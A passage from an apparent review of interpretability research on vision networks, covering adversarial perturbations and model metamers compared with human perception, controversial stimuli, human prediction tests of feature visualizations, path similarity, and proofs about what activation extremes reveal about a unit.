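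When people compared copies of a photograph perturbed using a convolutional network and a vision transformer, they more often chose the transformer's copy as the better example of the target. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people's choices correlated weakly with the difference in edge strength. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This fits the evidence that some non-robust features overlap with visible ones, but the perturbations came from several networks at once, so we can learn little from them about the quirks of any single network.

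### Images that a network treats as equal

An adversarial perturbation changes a network's answer but not people's. The reverse can happen with a model metamer, an image that produces nearly the same activations as a photograph in a chosen layer, however different it looks to people. If a layer only adds neighbouring pixels in pairs, it gives 10 for both (10, 0) and (5, 5), so every later layer responds to both in the same way.

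Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers by starting with noise and following the gradient to reduce the difference between its activations and a photograph's. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than two random photographs' activations match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph. Then they asked people to assign each metamer to one of 16 categories.

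Metamers for early layers looked much like the original photographs. People recognized metamers for the last layers of ten standard networks at little better than the 6% rate expected from guessing, and many of these images looked like noise. The same was true for networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture. A smoothness penalty made the images easier to recognize, but Feather and colleagues left such penalties out of their main test because they can hide the differences the test is meant to find.

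Metamers from robust networks were more recognizable, though still harder to recognize than photographs. Training on random noise of the same size didn't make metamers more recognizable. Among 25 robust networks, however, the more robust ones didn't have significantly more recognizable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet people recognized one's metamers much more easily than the other's.

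Other networks also failed to recognize many of the metamers, and they tended to fail on the same ones as people. This suggests that each network ignores some differences that both people and other networks notice. Failing the test shows that a network discards something people need to recognize the object, but passing wouldn't prove much, because a program that just copied its input would pass perfectly. Researchers can't run the test in the other direction, because they can't read a person's activations closely enough to compute a gradient, although *MAME* explores metamers using feedback from human observers.

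### Perturbations that change what people see

Large edits made with robust networks can change people's answers completely. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed altered photographs to people for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. The perturbations had a total length of up to 30, on images with pixel values from 0 to 1.

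At that limit, perturbations from a robust ResNet50 made about 90% of people's answers differ from the original category. When the perturbation was designed to suggest a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending in part of a photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, also failed, so the robust network's perturbations were an unusually efficient way to change the image.

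These perturbations are small only compared with the typical distance between ImageNet photographs, which is about 130. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly, changes each colour value by about 20 brightness steps, ten times the smallest change in the omelette experiment. Gaziv and colleagues chose this limit because random noise of the same length doesn't stop people from recognizing objects. The edits can add a visible snout or beak, and a person who then reports a new animal isn't making a mistake.

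Edits influenced people most when they were made using a network trained with perturbations of length 3. Training with length 1 or 10 made the edits less effective. Even with the best network, perturbations typically had to be about twice as strong to change people's answers as often as they changed another robust network's.

### Why transfer shows only partial overlap

An edit can transfer from a network to people even if they share only some of the features involved, so these results don't show that robust networks categorize images the way people do.

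Suppose a person calls an image a dog when snout + fur is above 1, and a network does so when fur + grass is above 1. An edit that follows the network's gradient adds fur and grass in equal amounts.

| Image | Snout | Fur | Grass | Person's total | Network's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the edit | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 (dog) | 2.4 (dog) |
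| Grass only | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 (dog) |
| Snout only | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 (dog) | 0 |

The edit works on both the person and the network because both use fur, but it has to be twice as strong to work on the person, who doesn't respond to the grass. Yet they disagree completely about the last two images, which a transfer experiment would never show them. To find such disagreements, one has to search specifically for images on which their answers differ.

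### Images built to make networks disagree

Nobody can compute a gradient through a person, but it is possible to search for images on which two networks disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced images optimized for this purpose. If network A should answer "7" and network B should answer "3", a simple score for an image x is

C(x) = min{P(A gives "7"), P(B gives "3")}.

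If the two probabilities are 95% and 60%, the score is 60%, and the search can improve it only by raising the second probability. When both are high, at least one network must disagree with whatever a person answers. An ordinary adversarial perturbation relies on the correct label staying the same, which becomes doubtful for large edits.

Golan and colleagues used this method to compare nine networks on handwritten digits and seven on CIFAR-10 photographs. When they paired two ordinary classifiers, the images usually looked meaningless, so people's answers were evidence against both. The networks that best predicted people's answers overall had learned what images in each class look like, either instead of or in addition to learning how to tell the classes apart. No network predicted a person's answers as well as other people's answers did.

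Meaningless images are a harsh test for a classifier because it was never trained to recognize the absence of an object. Reznik and colleagues therefore built their images with a generative model.

### Four robust networks against 60 people

Reznik and colleagues compared the four robust networks described earlier, ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. They made the images as follows:

1. Choose two networks and give each a different target from eight classes, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
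2. Generate a picture with BigGAN from 130 numbers. Two of these set the mixture of the target classes, and the rest control everything else.
3. Score the picture by adding the logarithms of the two target probabilities.
4. Use an evolutionary search to improve the 130 numbers, trying 22 candidates per generation for up to 500 generations.
5. Repeat this from eight random starts and keep the three pictures with the strongest disagreement, adding more runs if fewer than three qualify.

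There were 1,008 images, three for each combination of network pair (six) and ordered class pair (56). Sixty people each judged 168 of them, so every image received ten judgments. For each image, people chose between the two target labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They had no time limit and didn't know that the labels came from networks.

The table shows how often different predictions matched an individual person's choice. Guessing would give 50%.

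| Source of the prediction | Images | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the four networks | The 504 that targeted it | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | The 504 that targeted each network | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | The 504 that targeted other pairs | 64.6–72.0% |
| Each of 17 other robust networks | All 1,008 | 60.7–73.2% |

On images edited to target each network, ResNet-101's choices matched people's 51.3% of the time, ConvNeXt-L's 50.8%, Swin-L's 49.3% and ViT-B/16's 48.6%. None of these differs significantly from 50%. Disagreement among people doesn't explain the result, because the networks still matched people only 45.3–54.5% of the time on images where all ten people gave the same answer, and 48.0–52.6% of the time on choices that people called certain.

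A more sensitive measure, which ranges from −1 to 1, compared how strongly each network preferred a label with how confident people were. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10, both slightly but significantly above zero. The two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero.

The two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers, so each human choice matched exactly one of them, and the average score across the four networks had to be about 50% whatever people chose. People could still have sided with one network much more often than the others, but they favoured none of the four. If Swin-L had divided the classes as people do, it could have scored about 86%, leaving the other three with an average of about 38%. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating people whose choices followed each network in turn, and the network being followed scored 85.5–87.9%.

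### Peculiarities of one network and of all of them

The four networks did much better on images that targeted other pairs, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from peculiarities of the targeted networks. Results with metamers support the same conclusion. Someone who tests a network only with images made for other networks may miss its worst disagreements with people.

People might also have peculiarities that would appear if someone could run the same search on an individual brain. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) approaches this question by making images near the boundaries between a network's categories, which different people may see differently. It is fairer to compare people with networks that the search did not target, because the search has not directly exploited the peculiarities of either.

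On average, the 17 additional networks agreed with an individual person on 67.3% of the images, while two people agreed with each other on 81.3%. The 14-point gap is good evidence that robust networks differ from people in ways that aren't specific to one network. The networks agreed with one another on only 67.2% of the images, so they don't seem to share a single alternative way of responding to them. Networks with better accuracy under attack didn't agree with people significantly more often.

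This is compatible with the transfer results, because robust training constrains a network's outputs only within a small distance of the training photographs, and BigGAN's pictures can lie far outside that range. A network can respond to a snout or a patch of fur much as people do and still draw the boundary between "lion" and "race car" in a different place than they do.

The results may not apply to every kind of robust network. All 21 networks were designed to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, whereas Gaziv and colleagues got their best results with a limit on the total length of the change. Reznik and colleagues had only one trained copy of each network, so they couldn't tell whether a disagreement came from a network's design or from the random start of its training.

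### Agreement on ordinary photographs

Reznik and colleagues searched for disagreement and kept the strongest cases, so a score of 50% on these images doesn't mean that a network disagrees with people half the time in everyday use. Suppose two networks both agree with people on 900 of 1,000 photographs and disagree with each other on the other 100, where people side with each network half the time. Each network then agrees with people on 50% of those 100 photographs but on 95% of all 1,000.

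The ranking of networks can also depend on which images are tested. In Golan and colleagues' experiment with digits, the network that best predicted people's answers overall was worse than ordinary classifiers at predicting them for unaltered digits. On unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, the best predictor was an ordinary network first trained on ImageNet, but three other networks did better when the controversial images were included.

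A network can agree with people on most photographs but reach its answers for different reasons. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that separates pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image. This works because owners photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. The network could match people on nearly every test photograph without using any information about the animals themselves. Controversial images can reveal such a difference, but measuring how often it matters requires a random sample of the photographs the network will receive in use.

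## Measuring whether the images help people predict the network

People may be able to predict how a network will respond to a photograph even if they would label the photograph differently. If an image explains a unit well, people who have seen it should make better predictions about that unit. Asking them whether a feature makes sense is a weaker test, because their answers can't reveal a misunderstanding the way a wrong prediction can. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) had 16 students look at pictures of each feature and answer "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it was interpretable. Someone who mistook a fur detector for a dog-head detector would answer "Yes".

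### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced the standard prediction test. A person sees two new photographs and has to pick the one that strongly activates a channel, while the other activates it very little. Nine reference images that activate the channel most appear on one side, and nine that activate it least appear on the other. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

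The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks made predictions for 45 channels of GoogLeNet. The second experiment used 80 channels and 23 people, 13 of them without this background, and varied the number of reference images.

| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
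| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Nine high, nine low | 82% | 92% |
| Second | Nine high, nine low | 72% | 91% |
| Second | One high | 64% | 73% |

The synthetic images helped people predict the network, but photographs helped more. Without any reference images, people did little better than chance. With photographs, they were also more confident, and they gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experts did no better than other people. Choosing channels that looked especially interpretable also made little difference, so an unlucky selection of channels doesn't explain the gap between synthetic images and photographs.

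Accuracy understates the gap because guesses are often right. If people know the answer on a share k of the trials and otherwise guess with accuracy b, their overall accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)b, so

k = (a − b)/(1 − b).

With b = 50%, the first experiment's accuracies of 82% and 92% mean that people knew the answer 64% and 84% of the time.

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test also uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people want to know how a network responds to natural images. The synthetic images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs. Stopping the search earlier removed this difference, but the resulting images had little contrast and little meaningful content. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found in *Don't trust your eyes* that GoogLeNet processes synthetic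 images differently from photographs, which is another possible reason for the gap.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

The main argument for synthetic images is that they separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, covering a different part of each with a square 40% as wide as the image. They placed one square to lower the activation as much as possible and the other to keep it as high as possible. People had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knows that a channel responds to fur, for instance, should pick the copy where more fur is visible.

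The experiment covered 18 channels and recruited 323 people online. The main analysis used five groups of 50 people, all of whom had passed attention checks. The group that saw no reference images got 60% right, and the group that saw nine synthetic images got 67%. The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, and got 66–67%.

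People could reach 60% without reference images because some covered areas are obviously more important than others. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object would have scored about 63%. With b = 60% in the formula above, an accuracy of 67% means the synthetic images supplied the answer on only about one trial in six.

The synthetic images therefore gave people no measurable advantage in identifying causes. But photographs also lost the advantage they had in the two-image test. Both copies come from the same photograph, so people can't answer by picking the one that looks more like the reference images overall. This suggests that general resemblance helped people in the earlier test. They can't have relied mainly on recognizing the same kind of object, because few of the reference photographs shared an ImageNet label with the photograph in the question. Similar colours or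 settings could still have helped.

The tie could also mean that the test isn't sensitive enough to detect a difference. A large square often covers several features at once, and some pairs of copies had similar activations. People tended to do better when the activations differed more. Even the two researchers who designed the experiment scored only 1–6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

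### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

GoogLeNet is an old network, and the synthetic images might have worked better on others. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) therefore repeated the two-image test on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They chose 84 units at random from each network and collected 30 answers per unit for each kind of reference image. Across all their experiments, 76,000 answers passed the quality checks.

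They also adjusted the settings for each unit, because those tuned for GoogLeNet worked poorly on other networks. Their program searched for the strongest diversity term that still let the synthetic images activate the unit at least as much as any photograph in the dataset, so weak activation can't explain poor results.

With photographs as references, people got about 80% right for every network. They scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, than on GoogLeNet, although most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did on all seven networks where the researchers tested both. The researchers left out synthetic images for the two vision transformers because they found no method they trusted for generating them. Synthetic images for a robust ResNet-50 were much more helpful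 than those for an ordinary one, but less helpful than photographs.

The scores fell sharply when the photographs in the question were less extreme. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most strongly activating photographs with ones from the 99th percentile, where only one photograph in a hundred activated the unit more, and made the weakly activating ones less extreme too. Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs stayed higher but also dropped substantially, and the units that had been easiest to predict didn't always stay easy. High scores on the original test therefore show that people can recognize a unit's strongest responses, a tiny part of its behaviour.

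All three studies used versions of the same 2017 method for generating synthetic images. Newer methods might do better, but their images would need to outperform photographs on a test like this before anyone could say that they explain a unit better.

### Getting the right answer by elimination

Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants noticed another weakness in the two-image test. If one photograph clearly resembles the weakly activating references, people can rule it out and choose the other without knowing what the unit detects. For example, if those references show corn and one of the two photographs also shows corn, the answer must be the other one.

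Colin and colleagues measured how much this helps. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's range (rank 25,000 of 50,000), which should reveal almost nothing about what excites the unit. If the test measured only people's understanding of the unit, they should have scored 50%.

| Network | People | Answers | Accuracy in the control | Published accuracy |
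| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 83% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 80% |

Both control scores are significantly above chance, so the test makes units look easier to understand than they are. The size of this error differs between networks. ResNet-50 had the higher published score, but that score is only 23 points above its control score, compared with about 26 points for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses when the control scores are subtracted.

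But the reversal depends on how one corrects for the control. ResNet-50 could have gained at most 40 points over its control score, while ViT-B/32 could have gained 46.4. The formula for k adjusts for this and gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. The formula assumes that people use elimination only when they don't otherwise know the answer, which may not be true. The control is good evidence against trusting the published order, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

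Elimination is a less serious problem when comparing photographs with synthetic images on the same network. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, people still did better with photographs than with synthetic images when they saw only one strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two other tasks that don't include a wrong answer people could rule out. In the first, people click where they think a feature appears in a new photograph. In the second, they describe the feature in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Before either task, they see a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heatmaps that show where the feature responds in each one.

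The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. Colin and colleagues chose 559 photographs covering a wide range of objects and, for each, selected the three features that contributed most to the network's label. This let them compare features that have similar functions in different networks. About 440 people took part, and the 377 who passed the quality checks gave about 13,400 usable answers.

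They scored each click using a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked pixel, and let m be the share with a value below the heatmap's average. The score is

s = 0.5 p/m if p is below m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

If the average value is higher than 70% of the pixels, a click on a pixel higher than 85% of them scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.3 = 0.75. A click on a pixel with the average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance.

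But random clicks don't average 0.5 unless m is also 0.5. Clicks where the heatmap is below its average score 0.25 on average and the rest score 0.75, so the expected score for random clicking is 0.75 − 0.5m. For a feature confined to a small spot, m might be 0.9, and random clicks would then average only 0.30. The scale therefore puts features with a small, focused response at a disadvantage. Since networks with more focused features scored higher in the study, correcting this would probably widen the differences between networks.

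They scored the descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and small crops from the nine photographs, and unrelated pairs score about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. Neither score directly measures what the feature detects. If a feature responds to fur, for example, several people could write "dog" and score well on both. The table gives confidence ratings and the median for each measure, with the click scores multiplied by 100.

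| Network | Trained on | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
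| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are foundation models, trained for many uses. All four scored lower than ViT-B, a network of similar size trained only to classify images. Differences in ability don't seem to explain this, because accuracy on image classification and two other tasks didn't significantly predict how interpretable the features were. But with only six networks, the study could easily miss a real relationship.

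The size of ViT-B's lead in the clicking task also depends on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with another method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and both DINOv3 and CLIP overtook ViT-S. ViT-B remained first and SigLIP stayed near the bottom, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact order.

The clicking task may also have a shortcut, which is to ignore the explanation and click on the labelled object. This could work quite well because the features were important for the network's label, so they probably often appear on that object. A group that saw no explanation would show how much this matters, but the study didn't include one.

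Everyone saw the synthetic image, photographs and heatmaps together, so the study can't show how much the synthetic image contributed. The earlier test with covered photographs gives some reason to doubt that it contributed much, since a mixture of synthetic images and photographs worked no better than photographs alone.

### Confidence and correctness

People's confidence can be misleading. They were more confident when describing DINOv2's features than those of any other network, yet DINOv2 came last for clicks and agreement and second to last for plausibility. Across the study, confidence had a correlation of only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. People may feel sure because the pictures show a familiar object, even when the feature responds to only part of it or to something in the background.

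People's confidence gives some indication of how accurate they are. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, people were both more accurate and more confident with photographs than with synthetic images. But they disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and their average rating was neutral, so a researcher who asks a few colleagues whether an image makes sense could get almost any answer.

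### VITAL's user studies

Görgün and colleagues ran two user studies of VITAL. Besides giving the free descriptions, the 58 people in the first study rated from 1 to 5 how well each class image fitted the name of its class, and how well each image for an internal unit matched photographs that strongly activated the unit. VITAL's images received far more high ratings than the other methods' images in both parts.

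These ratings somewhat favour VITAL. Knowing the class name makes it easier to see the intended object in an unclear image. For internal units, people compared the images with the kind of photographs that VITAL is designed to match. High ratings show that the images match those photographs, but they don't show that people can predict what the unit will do.

The second study is more useful because it tested people's predictions. It ran the covered-photograph test with 42 people, using four class logits and nine internal units of ResNet50.

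| Method | Correct for classes | Confidence (out of 3) | Correct for internal units | Confidence (out of 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VITAL | 100% | 2.81 | 95.2% | 2.43 |
| MACO | 92.9% | 2.51 | 88.9% | 2.14 |
| Fourier recipe | 90.5% | 2.45 | 87.3% | 2.05 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 2.62 | | |

VITAL scored highest on the internal units, but by a small margin. The percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, with 120 correct for VITAL and 112 for MACO. That gap of eight could fairly easily be due to chance, especially with only nine units.

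The scores are also much higher than the 67% in the original version of this test, so the questions were probably easier. Every group in the study saw explanatory images, so it is impossible to tell how many answers people could have worked out from the covered photographs alone. The study provides some evidence that VITAL is better than MACO for this purpose. But no group saw photographs as references, so it doesn't show whether VITAL is better than showing people the photographs it started from.

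### Running a small test

A test that compares synthetic images with photographs needs three groups of trials. People see synthetic images in the first, the photographs that activate the unit most in the second, and photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range in the third. The third group provides a baseline for how well people do without a real explanation. Everything else should be the same across the groups, including the number of reference images.

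Leaving out the weakly activating references makes it harder to answer by elimination. Using two photographs with the same label in each question, such as two dogs with different coats, also helps, because recognizing the object is then not enough to answer. The question photographs must differ from the references, and some should activate the unit less strongly, because a test that uses only the extremes provides little evidence about ordinary behaviour.

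The units should be chosen at random, and testing many units is better than asking many questions about a few. In a pilot study with 80 units, Colin and colleagues found that average scores from random sets of 30 units typically differed from the full average by 1.4 percentage points. Using all 80 units but only one photograph and three answers for each gave a typical error of 2.8 points. More complicated tasks limit how many units can be tested. When Chiaburu and colleagues asked 21 people to rate 16 patches in each of ten images, testing two features took an average of 25 minutes.

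With 42 units and 30 people, a simple two-image test could work as follows:

1. Divide the units at random into three sets of 14.
2. Give each person one set with synthetic images, one with strongly activating photographs and one with photographs from the middle of the range.
3. Rotate the sets between people, so that every unit appears equally often with each kind of reference and nobody sees the same unit twice.
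4. Start with a few practice questions, and mix in about five questions with obvious answers to check attention.
5. Record each answer and a confidence rating before giving any feedback.

This produces 420 answers for each kind of reference image. At an accuracy of around 70%, the margin of error for the difference between two kinds is about 6 percentage points, or somewhat more because units vary. The test could probably detect a gap as large as the 10 points in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, but it would miss a gap of 2 or 3 points. To allow for differences between units, the analysis should compute the gap for each unit and then average the gaps.

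Researchers should fix the rules for excluding people before the test begins. Recruiting extra people is also sensible, since Zimmermann and colleagues had to discard 43% of the answers in their study of nine networks, and Colin and colleagues excluded about 14% of participants. Paying 50 people for about 15 minutes each would cost about $190 before fees at $15 an hour, a rate that several of these studies aimed for.

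The results should include accuracy for all three kinds of reference image, because accuracy with the third kind is the baseline b in the formula for k. If people score 75% with synthetic images and 65% with photographs from the middle of the range, they got the answer from the synthetic images on about 29% of trials. Plotting accuracy at each level of confidence would show whether people know when an image has helped them.

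## Checking whether the network processes these images as it does photographs

When people make poor predictions from a picture, the problem could be the picture or the people. We can test the picture without human judgments by comparing the network's activations for it with its activations for photographs. A picture made to raise the "cat" logit should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. If it doesn't, it raises the logit in a different way and is weak evidence about how the network recognizes cats.

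### Path similarity

Geirhos and colleagues ran this test on GoogLeNet, which they call Inception-V1, in a study that came out in 2023 and that the machine learning conference ICML published in 2024. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten pictures for each class logit with the method from *Feature Visualization*. After discarding images that the network misclassified, they measured similarity layer by layer:

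1. Record the activation of every unit in the layer for every image.
2. Correlate the activations for pairs of photographs from the same class, and call the average s.
3. Do the same for pairs of photographs from different classes, and call the average d.
4. Do the same for each class picture paired with photographs of its class, and call the average v.
5. Compute the path similarity, (v − d)/(s − d).

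A score of 1 means that the picture resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of unrelated things do. For example, if s is 0.40, d is 0.30 and v is 0.32, the score is 0.2.

They used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the activations. If a picture makes every unit respond ten times as strongly as a photograph does, the order stays the same and the correlation is 1, so strong responses alone can't lower the score. Two other similarity measures led to the same conclusion.

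The scores stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, meaning that the activations for a class picture resembled those for photographs of its class about as much as activations for cats resemble those for aeroplanes or pizzas. The scores rose in the last third, where some rise is unsurprising because the search was increasing the logit for that class.

A good picture of a dog may differ from photographs of dogs because it leaves out whatever merely accompanies the dog. A picture of fur alone, for example, wouldn't activate the units that respond to grass. But this doesn't explain scores near 0 in the middle layers, where object parts begin to appear, because a good picture should still have more in common with photographs of dogs than photographs of aeroplanes do.

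The layout of the pictures may explain more. The correlation treats the same filter at two positions as two different units. The largest layer compared, for example, has 802,816 values (64 channels on a 112 × 112 grid). Photographs often have one object near the middle, whereas class pictures tend to repeat fragments across the frame, so a class picture could score low even if it activated the right filters. Averaging each channel over its positions before computing the correlation would show how much this matters, but none of the three published versions includes this test.

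A reviewer asked whether the class pictures fail just because they are unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the same-class and different-class averages on two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is slightly harder, and NINCO shows only things outside those classes. Even in NINCO, photographs of the same kind of thing were much more similar to one another than class pictures were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore can't fully explain the result. The class pictures could still be much further from the training data than NINCO is, since NINCO consists of real photographs.

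The study concludes that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is broader than the evidence, which covers only class logits in one network, visualized with one method from 2017. Newer methods might score higher, but a method's design can make a high score easy to get. VITAL, for example, adjusts its images until their activations match those of photographs, which should almost guarantee a high score.

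A high score also can't show that a picture isolates the right feature. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

### Channels that never respond to photographs

The mismatch can be more extreme in silent channels, which never activate on any image in the training set. (Geirhos and colleagues call them silent units.) Activation maximization may still find an image that activates one, because the search isn't limited to photographs. A viewer can't tell from that image alone that no training image activates the channel.

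Suppose a channel measures how furry an image is and activates only above a score of 10. If the furriest training photograph scores 8 and an optimized image scores 60, the optimized image shows fur, but the channel contributes nothing when the network classifies a photograph of a dog.

A channel that does activate can also have little effect, depending on the weights that connect it to the next layer. If a fur channel has an activation of 4, a connecting weight of 0.5 adds 2 to a unit in the next layer, a weight of −0.5 subtracts 2, and a weight of 0 adds nothing. The same channel can therefore be evidence for "dog", evidence against "car" and irrelevant to "volcano".

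Activation maximization can't distinguish these cases. The gradient runs from an internal channel back to the pixels without passing through later layers, so replacing every weight in those layers wouldn't change the picture. At best, the picture shows what excites the channel. Finding out what the channel does for the network also requires looking at where its output goes.

### Two units with the same extremes

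Even a perfect search finds only the image that excites a unit most, and perhaps the one that excites it least, but people want to know how the unit responds to all other images. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, without further knowledge about the unit, those extremes can't guarantee a useful prediction of these responses.

A unit with a single input is enough to show why. Let x be the amount of fur in an image, from 0 for none to 1 for an image full of it, and consider two possible units:

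f₁(x) = 0.02x + 1.96 max(0, x − 0.5)

f₂(x) = 1.98x − 1.96 max(0, x − 0.5)

| Amount of fur | Response of f₁ | Response of f₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 0.505 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both responses increase from 0 to 1 with the amount of fur, so activation maximization would produce an image full of fur for both. But for an image that is half fur, f₁ is close to 0 and f₂ is close to 1.

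Someone who sees only the extremes has to make the same prediction for both units. At x = 0.5, a prediction of 0.5 is wrong by 0.49 for each unit, and any other prediction is worse for one of them. Someone who had seen no picture, and knew only that responses lie between 0 and 1, could also predict 0.5 and be wrong by at most 0.5. Seeing the picture therefore barely reduces the worst-case error, and the viewer still can't tell whether the response is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

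The general proof likewise takes any unit whose response varies and constructs two others with the same extremes but very different responses in between. Every rule for interpreting the extremes therefore fails on at least one of them. Showing more peaks doesn't solve the problem, because two units can agree on their ten strongest images and differ elsewhere. The argument therefore also applies to collections of the most activating photographs.

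### What would make a unit predictable

Knowing more about the unit can rule out some of the alternatives. Geirhos and colleagues examined a range of assumptions and found that most were too weak.

| What is known about the unit | Do its extremes predict its other responses? |
| --- | --- |
| It is part of a neural network, trained or untrained | No |
| Its response only ever rises, or only ever falls, as the inputs increase | No |
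| Its response is convex, so its graph never goes above a straight line between two of its points | No, but the guaranteed error falls from half the range to a quarter |
| Its response can't change faster than a known rate | Only if that rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs with fixed ranges, plus a constant | Not in general |
| It is a weighted sum of one input, plus a constant | Yes, exactly |
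| Its response never changes | Yes, exactly |

Knowing that the network was trained helps only if one also knows something about the training data, because each of the two fur units would be the best possible fit to some set of data.

A limit on the rate of change helps when it is strict. If the fur response can't change by more than 1.2 times the change in x, then for a unit that goes from 0 to 1, the response to half an image of fur must be between 0.4 and 0.6. Once the limit reaches 2, the worst case is as bad as before. Ordinary image networks have much higher rates. If an edit of 4/255 per pixel value moves a class probability from nearly 1 to nearly 0, the rate is about 64. Robust networks change more slowly near photographs, which may be one reason their synthetic images helped people more, but their training doesn't guarantee a low rate everywhere.

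The result for weighted sums is surprising because they are so simple. For example, an image might have two pixels, with values a on the left and b on the right, each between 0 and 1. One unit computes 0.99a − 0.01b + 0.01 and depends almost entirely on the left pixel. Another computes 0.01a − 0.99b + 0.99 and depends almost entirely on the right pixel. Both units give their maximum, 1, when the left pixel is white and the right one is black, and their minimum, 0, when the colours are swapped. But when both pixels are white, the first unit gives 0.99 and the second gives 0.01.

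The picture is ambiguous here because each pixel changes as much as it is allowed to, however small its weight. If the search instead limited the total length of the change, each pixel would change in proportion to its weight. The first unit's picture would then change mostly on the left and the second's mostly on the right. This is consistent with the proofs, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a suitable constraint during the search could make weighted sums predictable. A constraint can therefore sometimes add information about a unit as well as make the picture easier to read.

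### Are more linear units easier to interpret?

The theory suggests that people should find a unit easier to interpret the more it behaves like a weighted sum. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units for which the study of nine networks had already measured how well people predict their responses. For each unit, they started from the 20 photographs that activated it most and ran activation maximization for 512 steps. They recorded the angle between the gradients at successive steps, which would be zero for a weighted sum because its gradient is the same everywhere.

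Units with smaller angles at the start of the search tended to be easier for people, with a correlation of −0.36. Including later steps weakened the correlation. A second measure, how far the search strayed from a straight line between its first and last images, had a correlation of only 0.02 with people's scores.

They reasonably call this very preliminary evidence. A correlation of −0.36 leaves most of the variation between units unexplained, and the result depends on the choice of steps and measure. The evidence would be more convincing if someone trained networks to have more linear units and found that people predicted those units better.

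### Trained networks are not arbitrary functions

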